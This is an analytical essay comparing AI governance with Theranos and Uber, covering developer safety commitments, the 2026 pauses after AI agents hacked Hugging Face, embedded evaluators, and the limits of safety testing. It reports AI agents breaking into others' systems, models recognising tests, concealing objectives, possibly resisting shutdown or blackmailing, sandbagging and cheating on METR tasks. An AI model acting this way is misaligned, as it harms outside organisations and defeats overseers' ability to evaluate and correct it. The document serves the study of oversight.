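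*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI systems, from courts that use sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost rated the FDA's system for AI medical devices the strongest on accountability. The FDA has authorized over 1,250 devices, most of them narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess, and it can recall those that fail. Rost argues that supervision weakens as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. But he made all the ratings himself. The weakest arrangements were also the voluntary ones, so the results may show only that voluntary commitments work badly, regardless of the technology.

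Even officials with legal powers have trouble getting information from AI developers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that developers had been filing incident reports but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

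OpenAI's experience supports her. Its engineers saw unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to a United Nations panel whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize. Even if a law had required OpenAI to report incidents promptly, regulators would not have learned much in May. Theranos's managers knew that the Edison was failing, and inspectors could find the evidence in its files, but evidence of problems with AI agents may be in logs that nobody has read.

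AI also changes faster than lawmakers work. California's utilities regulator wrote rules for ride-hailing in 2013, about a year after Uber launched its cheaper service there, and the basic service has changed little since. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

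California's dependence on the industry could make its officials more lenient. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Uber became hard to ban because voters liked it, and the state's need for tax revenue could also protect AI developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI, but he asked the court to change the company's practices, not to shut it down.

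### Laws before a catastrophe

In 1988, Congress passed the law that CMS later enforced against Theranos, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratories had missed signs of cervical cancer. Safety laws often follow a scandal, but SB 53 did not. Newsom asked experts for advice in 2024, and they recommended that policy take account of predictions and simulations as well as harm already done. State senator Scott Wiener then used their recommendations to expand the bill. California and the EU already had incident-reporting rules in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas Arizona had no comparable rules when Uber's cars arrived.

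AI developers are also less able to avoid rules by moving elsewhere. Uber could avoid California's rules by moving its self-driving cars to Arizona. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trains the model, so avoiding them means giving up customers there. A company may accept that loss for a particular product, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU over regulatory uncertainty.

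Early laws are less useful if regulators can't use them to stop a company. California's motor vehicle department acted against Uber within a week in 2016 because the cars could not legally use the roads without the department's registration. No American agency licenses frontier models, so none can stop a developer by revoking a licence. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, Bonta was asking a court for an order and the European Commission was still reading OpenAI's answers. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act as quickly as California did, and unlike Uber, a developer could not avoid the order by moving to another state.

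## Do public safety commitments make AI developers different?

Frontier AI developers have published far more safety promises than Theranos or Uber did, and outsiders can check some of them. Theranos told customers and investors that its tests were accurate, but it never published a rule for when it would stop, such as an error rate above which it would withdraw the Edison. In September 2017 the federal road-safety agency invited companies testing automated cars to publish assessments of their own safety. Waymo did so the next month, but Uber didn't publish its first assessment until November 2018, more than seven months after its car killed Herzberg. AI developers' promises protect the public only if the developers keep them when that is expensive.

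### What developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI did not. The signatories promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognize AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models could and could not do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

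The companies intended to keep these commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a new model that equalled GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, was not covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

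METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea behind these frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. They consist mostly of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer must have strong protections against theft and misuse before releasing it. Such a rule is useful because the company writes it before it knows which model will cross the threshold or how much a delay will cost.

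### Grading the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company brought in outside red-teamers and whether it limited access to model weights to the staff who needed it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

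OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no published evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how. Some commitments were also a poor fit for some signatories, since a few develop hardly any models of their own.

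High scores also call for caution, because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks. One question was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. A story like this could not lower a company's score. Wang and colleagues thought the exclusion was fairer because each company controlled its own grade by deciding what to publish, but it also favours companies that are good at publicity.

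Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what 12 frameworks would oblige a company to do. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' handling of risk. They graded the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who in the company makes the decisions.

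| | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% |
| Median of the 12 companies | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% |
| Imaginary company with the best existing practice on every criterion | 54% |

The last row suggests that companies could do much better by adopting practices already in their rivals' frameworks. The gap was widest on governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

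Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. OpenAI (2025), describing its approach for the Paris summit, said it verifies that its safety measures reduce risk "to acceptable levels" before releasing a model. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how much risk OpenAI will accept. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development, and left unclear who could make them.

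Several companies measured the danger of a new model against what competitors had already released. If each release may add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰) without any developer breaking its own rules.

The low grades partly reflect the standard. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their safety practices, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had led the earlier paper that supplied the standard. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so they could not tell whether a company followed its own rules or took unwritten precautions. California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework, which makes the promises more serious but also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will".

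Which models a framework covers matters as much as its wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to OpenAI's released models but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic earned its top grade for a policy that it has since rewritten. From 2023 the policy included a pledge to pause training more powerful models if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Daily Sabah, the new version has one column for what Anthropic will do by itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise to do alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a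 significant lead over a competitor.

This change has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival kept going, the rival would soon have the most capable models, and Anthropic would lose revenue and influence that it could have used to make AI safer. A developer that is far ahead can pause with less risk of being overtaken. But the condition permits a pause only when Anthropic has a significant lead. If two developers were a few weeks apart and both followed this rule, neither would stop, even if both had alarming test results. Developers also have the most reason to cut corners when the race is close.

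In June, Anthropic tried to solve this problem by proposing a worldwide system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. Daily Sabah noted that both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks at the time. A joint pause would also require a way for each company to confirm that the others had stopped, and none exists.

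Before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had found companies weakening their frameworks, often without explaining why. A company may have a good reason to change a rule, for example if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. The researchers recommended that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders could tell whether a change fixed a mistake or weakened a commitment.

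### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke into other organizations' computers. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI in September. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

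Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully.

| What the company held back | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | OpenAI's account | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic, summer: riskier training environments for several weeks, and external cybersecurity tests | Anthropic's account | Undisclosed |
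| OpenAI, September: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | OpenAI's account | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, October: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal's report | Perhaps as much as $1 billion a month |
| Anthropic, from November: start of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Amodei's statement | Undisclosed |

Outsiders can most easily confirm a shelved release, because customers can see which models are on sale. The only public evidence for the training pauses is the companies' own statements. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but did not confirm that any training stopped afterwards.

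The $1 billion figure is a rough estimate of what OpenAI lost by shelving the model. It is the amount by which OpenAI's November revenue fell short of its internal forecast, so it is accurate only if the missing model caused the whole shortfall. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong competitor that Anthropic released in September, probably caused some of it.

Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, so stopping after an incident does not distinguish AI developers from Uber. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint. If the Journal's report is right, OpenAI gave up a product because of a test result, before the product had hurt any customer. Theranos, by contrast, kept selling blood tests while its machines failed quality control.

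The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured commitments about this kind of decision. The group says the OpenAI Foundation must answer for how it handled the incident, and sees early warning signs that the foundation's oversight is too weak.

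### Evaluators inside the companies

In the past, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the finished model also cannot tell whether the developer monitors all its internal use, or how staff respond to a warning.

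On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, with "employee-like access" to its systems.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with it, and Anthropic agreed to pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money, but a damaging report about Claude would make it harder for the joint group to find customers.

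METR's appointment came closer to the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

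METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

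Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has no shares to sell. But other experts cannot check METR's judgement against the same evidence, which matters a lot when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also hard to dismiss, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could accelerate the race it worries about.

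OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but will also publish some findings.

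The terms Apollo accepted at OpenAI are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to internal Slack messages; OpenAI must approve the employees Apollo talks to |
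| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluators can say about the limits | Publicly question redactions | Explain how redactions and refusals affected their conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

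Several safety researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that an employee could normally talk to any colleague and read Slack. Employees know which problems the company has overlooked, but an evaluator with a list of approved contacts will mostly hear from people the company has chosen. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

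OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support his complaint.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which promised less, and did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge. The programme could plausibly meet the accord and still break the earlier pledge. So far, Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has partly kept its own.

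### Marketing or conviction

Critics doubt that developers mean their warnings. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, told reporters in June that the companies' talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm the public. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, he had argued that frightening claims also help raise money because they make the technology sound powerful. He asked why people who believed their product might destroy society would race to build it, and cited Anthropic's abandoned pledge as evidence that its talk of safety was hollow.

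Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered that the same people gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, when they had no product to market. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later gave $10 million to safety research. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked governments to regulate it.

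Alexander also points to people who gain nothing from alarming investors. He reports that in a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. The published paper by Katja Grace and colleagues gives about 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded, so "over half" is the top of the range, though the figure is still high. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he risked losing $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was gambling with people's lives.

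This is strong evidence that the founders believed their warnings when they first gave them, but weaker evidence about their motives now. A sincere belief can be useful to a business, and a founder can choose when to repeat it and what to ask for. In the same 2015 essay, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He presumably counted himself among the good guys, so his sincerity does not rule out Sacks's charge that developers want rules that favour them.

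One answer to Marcus's question about why they would race is that someone who thinks other people will build dangerous AI regardless might decide that a careful company should build it first. Amodei left OpenAI partly because he distrusted its approach to safety, and he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on roughly this reasoning. But a company that reasons this way will find it hard to stop when a rival is close, and Anthropic's February policy made an exception for that situation. So sincere and cynical founders may behave alike in a close race.

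Anthropic's IPO filing is the best test of the idea that the warnings are meant to impress investors. In it, Anthropic mentioned catastrophic and existential risks and told investors that its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But companies list risks largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Zvi found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If fear were Anthropic's main sales pitch, it probably would not have played down the danger to investors.

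### The promise not to bend

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. The promise makes no exception for cases where a competitor is catching up.

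Anthropic was more guarded in the filing that investors had read. On Zvi's reading, it told them that it would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that slowing AI development had to be an industry-wide effort. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes its warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that took fewer. Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time.

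The two statements are compatible if they are about different kinds of delay. Anthropic could hold back a model until it was satisfied with the tests, yet refuse to slow down just to slow the whole industry. They conflict when Anthropic has doubts about its next model and a rival is about to release one that is just as capable. Anthropic would then have to wait to keep Amodei's promise, but could continue under the February policy as Semafor described it.

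Investors can sue a company over misleading statements in its prospectus, but a chief executive's statement of intent is much harder to enforce. Lawyers therefore have good reason to word the filing cautiously, so it may understate what Anthropic would do, and Zvi thinks it does.

The delay Amodei announced soon afterwards fits both statements. Zvi judged in November that Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, so Anthropic was delaying its next model while it was ahead. Even the February policy allows a pause in that position. Waiting would be harder if Anthropic were in second place. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. At its third-quarter pace, that is more than $13 billion every three months from products customers buy largely because they are new.

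## Is an AI system harder to check than a blood test or a car's brakes?

Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary before trusting a new model depends on testing eventually being able to show when to trust it. Testing can show this for a blood test or a set of brakes because the testers know the right answer beforehand and have agreed how large an error to tolerate. For the safety of an AI model, nobody has a known right answer or an agreed tolerance for error. A model's capabilities are easier to check, and customers do much of that checking themselves.

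### Known answers and agreed margins

Laboratories can check quick cholesterol tests against a reference method that is slow and expensive but more accurate. A chemist adds a known quantity of cholesterol made with heavier atoms to the sample, then uses a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by weight, to measure the ratio of ordinary molecules to heavy ones. If the chemist adds 100 units and finds two ordinary molecules for every heavy one, the sample originally held 200 units. A commercial machine can use any method that gives nearly the same result.

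A doctor who doubts a blood test result can split the next sample and send the halves to two laboratories. Regulators also set the allowable error in advance. In the United States, a cholesterol result must fall within 10% of the accepted value, so a laboratory given a sample worth 200 passes with any answer from 180 to 220. For this proficiency testing, outside organizations send laboratories five samples three times a year, and a laboratory must usually get four of the five right. It must handle the samples exactly as it handles patients' blood.

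Brakes are even simpler to check. Under the federal standard for passenger cars, a car travelling at V kilometres an hour must stop on a dry road within 0.1V + 0.006V² metres, which is 70 metres from 100 km/h and 20 metres from 50 km/h. Anybody with a track and a measuring device can repeat the test. A few runs are enough because braking follows simple physics, so a car's stopping distance from one speed is a good guide to its stopping distance from similar speeds.

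### What those checks missed

Outsiders could check Theranos's results without its permission. In 2015 Brian Kidd, Joel Dudley and colleagues had 60 healthy adults in Arizona take the same 22 tests at Theranos and at two established laboratory companies. Theranos reported values outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two. But by then the company had been selling tests in pharmacies for well over a year.

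Proficiency testing should have exposed problems with the Edison sooner. Former employees told the Wall Street Journal in 2015 that Theranos had split some proficiency samples between the Edison and other manufacturers' machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker of prostate cancer. Balwani then told staff to keep the samples off the Edison and report only the other machines' results, the employees said. Theranos maintained that it had followed the rules. By the employees' account, the comparison revealed the discrepancies, but the company could choose which machine was tested.

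A demonstration is evidence only about the device shown. Tyler Shultz, a research engineer who spent eight months at Theranos and helped expose it, says the company hid its Edison device from regulators. He noticed a similar substitution in a film about Elizabeth Holmes released in October 2026. In an essay covered by the Los Angeles Times' *‘You Can See Everything’: Theranos whistleblower says Elizabeth Holmes is ‘still lying’* (2026), he complained that Holmes showed the director a later version of the device that Theranos had never finished or used on patients.

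The Volvo that killed Herzberg in Tempe would have passed a brake test, but Uber's software did not brake in time, and the operator was not watching the road. The fair comparison for an AI system is therefore the whole automated car, including its software and the person supervising it. No formula predicts that car's failures the way one predicts stopping distance, so the remaining option is to drive it a great deal and count them.

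In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

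### Three thousand clean trials

The same arithmetic applies to any system that testers judge by counting failures. If a system fails once in every 1,000 uses and the trials are independent, it has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. That chance falls to 5% at 2,995 trials. So if testers run about 3,000 trials and see no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, meaning that a system that failed at least that often would pass every trial at most about 5% of the time. To estimate how many failure-free trials they need to rule out a different failure rate with the same confidence, testers can divide 3 by that rate.

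| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day this rate would cause at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 10 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700. Uber's cars made 50,000 trips along the Tempe route without a death before the crash, but that record could rule out only a death rate above about one in 17,000 trips. At the national average, human drivers making ten-mile trips would kill somebody about once in nine million trips.

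An AI system is easier to test many times. A laboratory needs 3,000 blood samples to run 3,000 trials, whereas a tester can give a model 3,000 prompts in an afternoon. The tester can also restore the model to exactly the same state and try again, or examine the numbers inside it. If running enough trials were the only difficulty, AI would be easier to check than a blood test or a car's brakes.

However, the calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, so that each one adds new information, and typical of real use.

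### Long conversations and similar questions

People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so testers have no complete list of uses to sample from. They usually write some situations and then vary the wording. Suppose they write 100 situations and phrase each in 30 ways, for a total of 3,000 prompts. A model that handles one phrasing well will probably handle most of the others well too. If the outcomes within each situation have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for clustered samples divides 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the prompts give about as much information as 194 independent trials. A perfect score would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 65.

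Testing a model one question at a time can also miss a harmful aim spread across a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes research that Anthropic published on 13 November, which gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the aim. Anthropic therefore recommends simulating entire conversations and failing the model if it responds badly at any point. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each turn, it would fail in about 3% of 30-turn conversations. The real figure could be much higher, because a user may keep rewording a request until one version works.

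A tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well on a test that counts refusals as successes, but a person in distress may need a kind reply and directions to human help. There is no reference method for finding the right answer in such cases. Anthropic recommends consulting psychologists, biologists and political scientists, depending on the risk, but experts can disagree.

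Companies increasingly use other AI models to judge answers because there are too many for people to read. These judges may give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from the same company's models, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, testers can compensate by running 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000, but more trials do not help with a kind of failure the judge always misses.

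Malicious users are even less like a random sample. They look for the rare inputs that make a model misbehave and repeat whatever succeeds, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 offers little reassurance once someone has found an input that works. Testers can estimate how much skill and time an attack takes, but only by trying the attacks they can think of.

### When the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 trials then show how it behaves in real use, so a perfect score rules out failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher, rather than 1 in 1,000 or higher. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials is enough. Testers usually do not know what share it recognizes, so they cannot correct for it.

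In 2025, Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Developers have since released much more capable models. The study measured whether models could recognize tests when asked, so it does not show that they behave differently when they recognize one.

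Cars can behave differently under test too. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anybody intending it, so there may be no engineer to blame or line of code to find.

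Anthropic warned investors about the problem. In the version of its prospectus that Reuters and the Financial Times saw in September, it called its models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Eastern Eye. In the public version in October, it added that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how well their aims match their developer's) "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

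Warnings in a prospectus are partly legal protection, but Anthropic had made a similar admission in its *Risk Report* (2026), a safety assessment published in August. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company thinks.

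That assessment is far less precise than a cholesterol test with a 10% margin. Anthropic combined its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, a review of how it trained its current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It concluded that it was "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment across a model's behaviour. Combining several kinds of evidence is sensible when no single test is good enough. But two careful people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether "very unlikely" means one chance in 20 or one in 1,000, and a second laboratory could not settle the disagreement.

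### Abilities that testers miss

A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Testers may give it the wrong tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions, and the model might underperform deliberately. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. A blood analyser has a known limit of detection, below which it cannot tell a small amount of a substance from none, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for tests of AI models. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged that some abilities might be discovered only after a model's release.

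Laboratories learn what their machines can detect partly by testing samples with known contents, and AI researchers have tried something similar. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one planted flaw, but it suggests that access matters at least as much as the number of questions. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

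METR, the nonprofit that now has staff inside Anthropic, had a different problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. METR times skilled people doing a set of tasks, gives those tasks to a model, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time, which it calls the time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon came out at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

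How testers count cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose a model attempts a group of tasks 100 times, succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 57% if they leave those attempts out, and 70% if they count them as successes. Only the first figure is below 50%. When success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate greatly changes the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

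A spread of roughly 25 to one would be absurd in a cholesterol test. It doesn't show that METR was careless, since METR published the alternatives and did not consider the figures robust. Each way of counting is useful for a different question. Someone who wants to know what work the model can be trusted to finish should probably count cheating as failure, while a security specialist might care more that the model found a way to beat the scoring.

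Models also change much faster than blood tests do. If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, that result applies to the version tested, and a developer that changes the model, its instructions or its tools needs to repeat at least some of the trials. Older trials are still useful if the versions are similar, but testers cannot easily tell how similar they are. Anthropic now uses its models for much of its research, including safety research, and has told investors that misaligned models could undermine that work. According to CBS News, it also warned that a model could pass hard-to-detect flaws to its successors. A later model that inherits a flaw might be bad at detecting it.

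### What customers can try for themselves

These problems mostly concern safety. Customers can check many capability claims by trying the product, as Kidd and his colleagues did. A programmer can ask a model to fix a bug and see whether the program runs. In this respect the leading AI developers differ from Theranos, whose customers received a number they had no way of judging.

Marcus, the critic of AI hype, accepted this distinction when OpenAI was valued at about $150 billion. Some people were already comparing the company to Theranos, but he generally didn't, because OpenAI kept releasing products that customers could judge. He preferred the comparison to WeWork, a real business whose value investors had badly overestimated. He became less sure after an OpenAI employee posted a graph that projected steep improvement in the company's models. The vertical axis had no label, and the jump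 from GPT-4 to o1, then the newest model, appeared three times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus knew of no measure that gave such a result.

His worry applies to claims about future models, because nobody can try them yet. Claims about current models have held up better since he wrote. Many AI customers keep paying although they could leave at short notice, so they presumably find the products useful. But WeWork had paying customers too, so this does not show that OpenAI's valuation is right.

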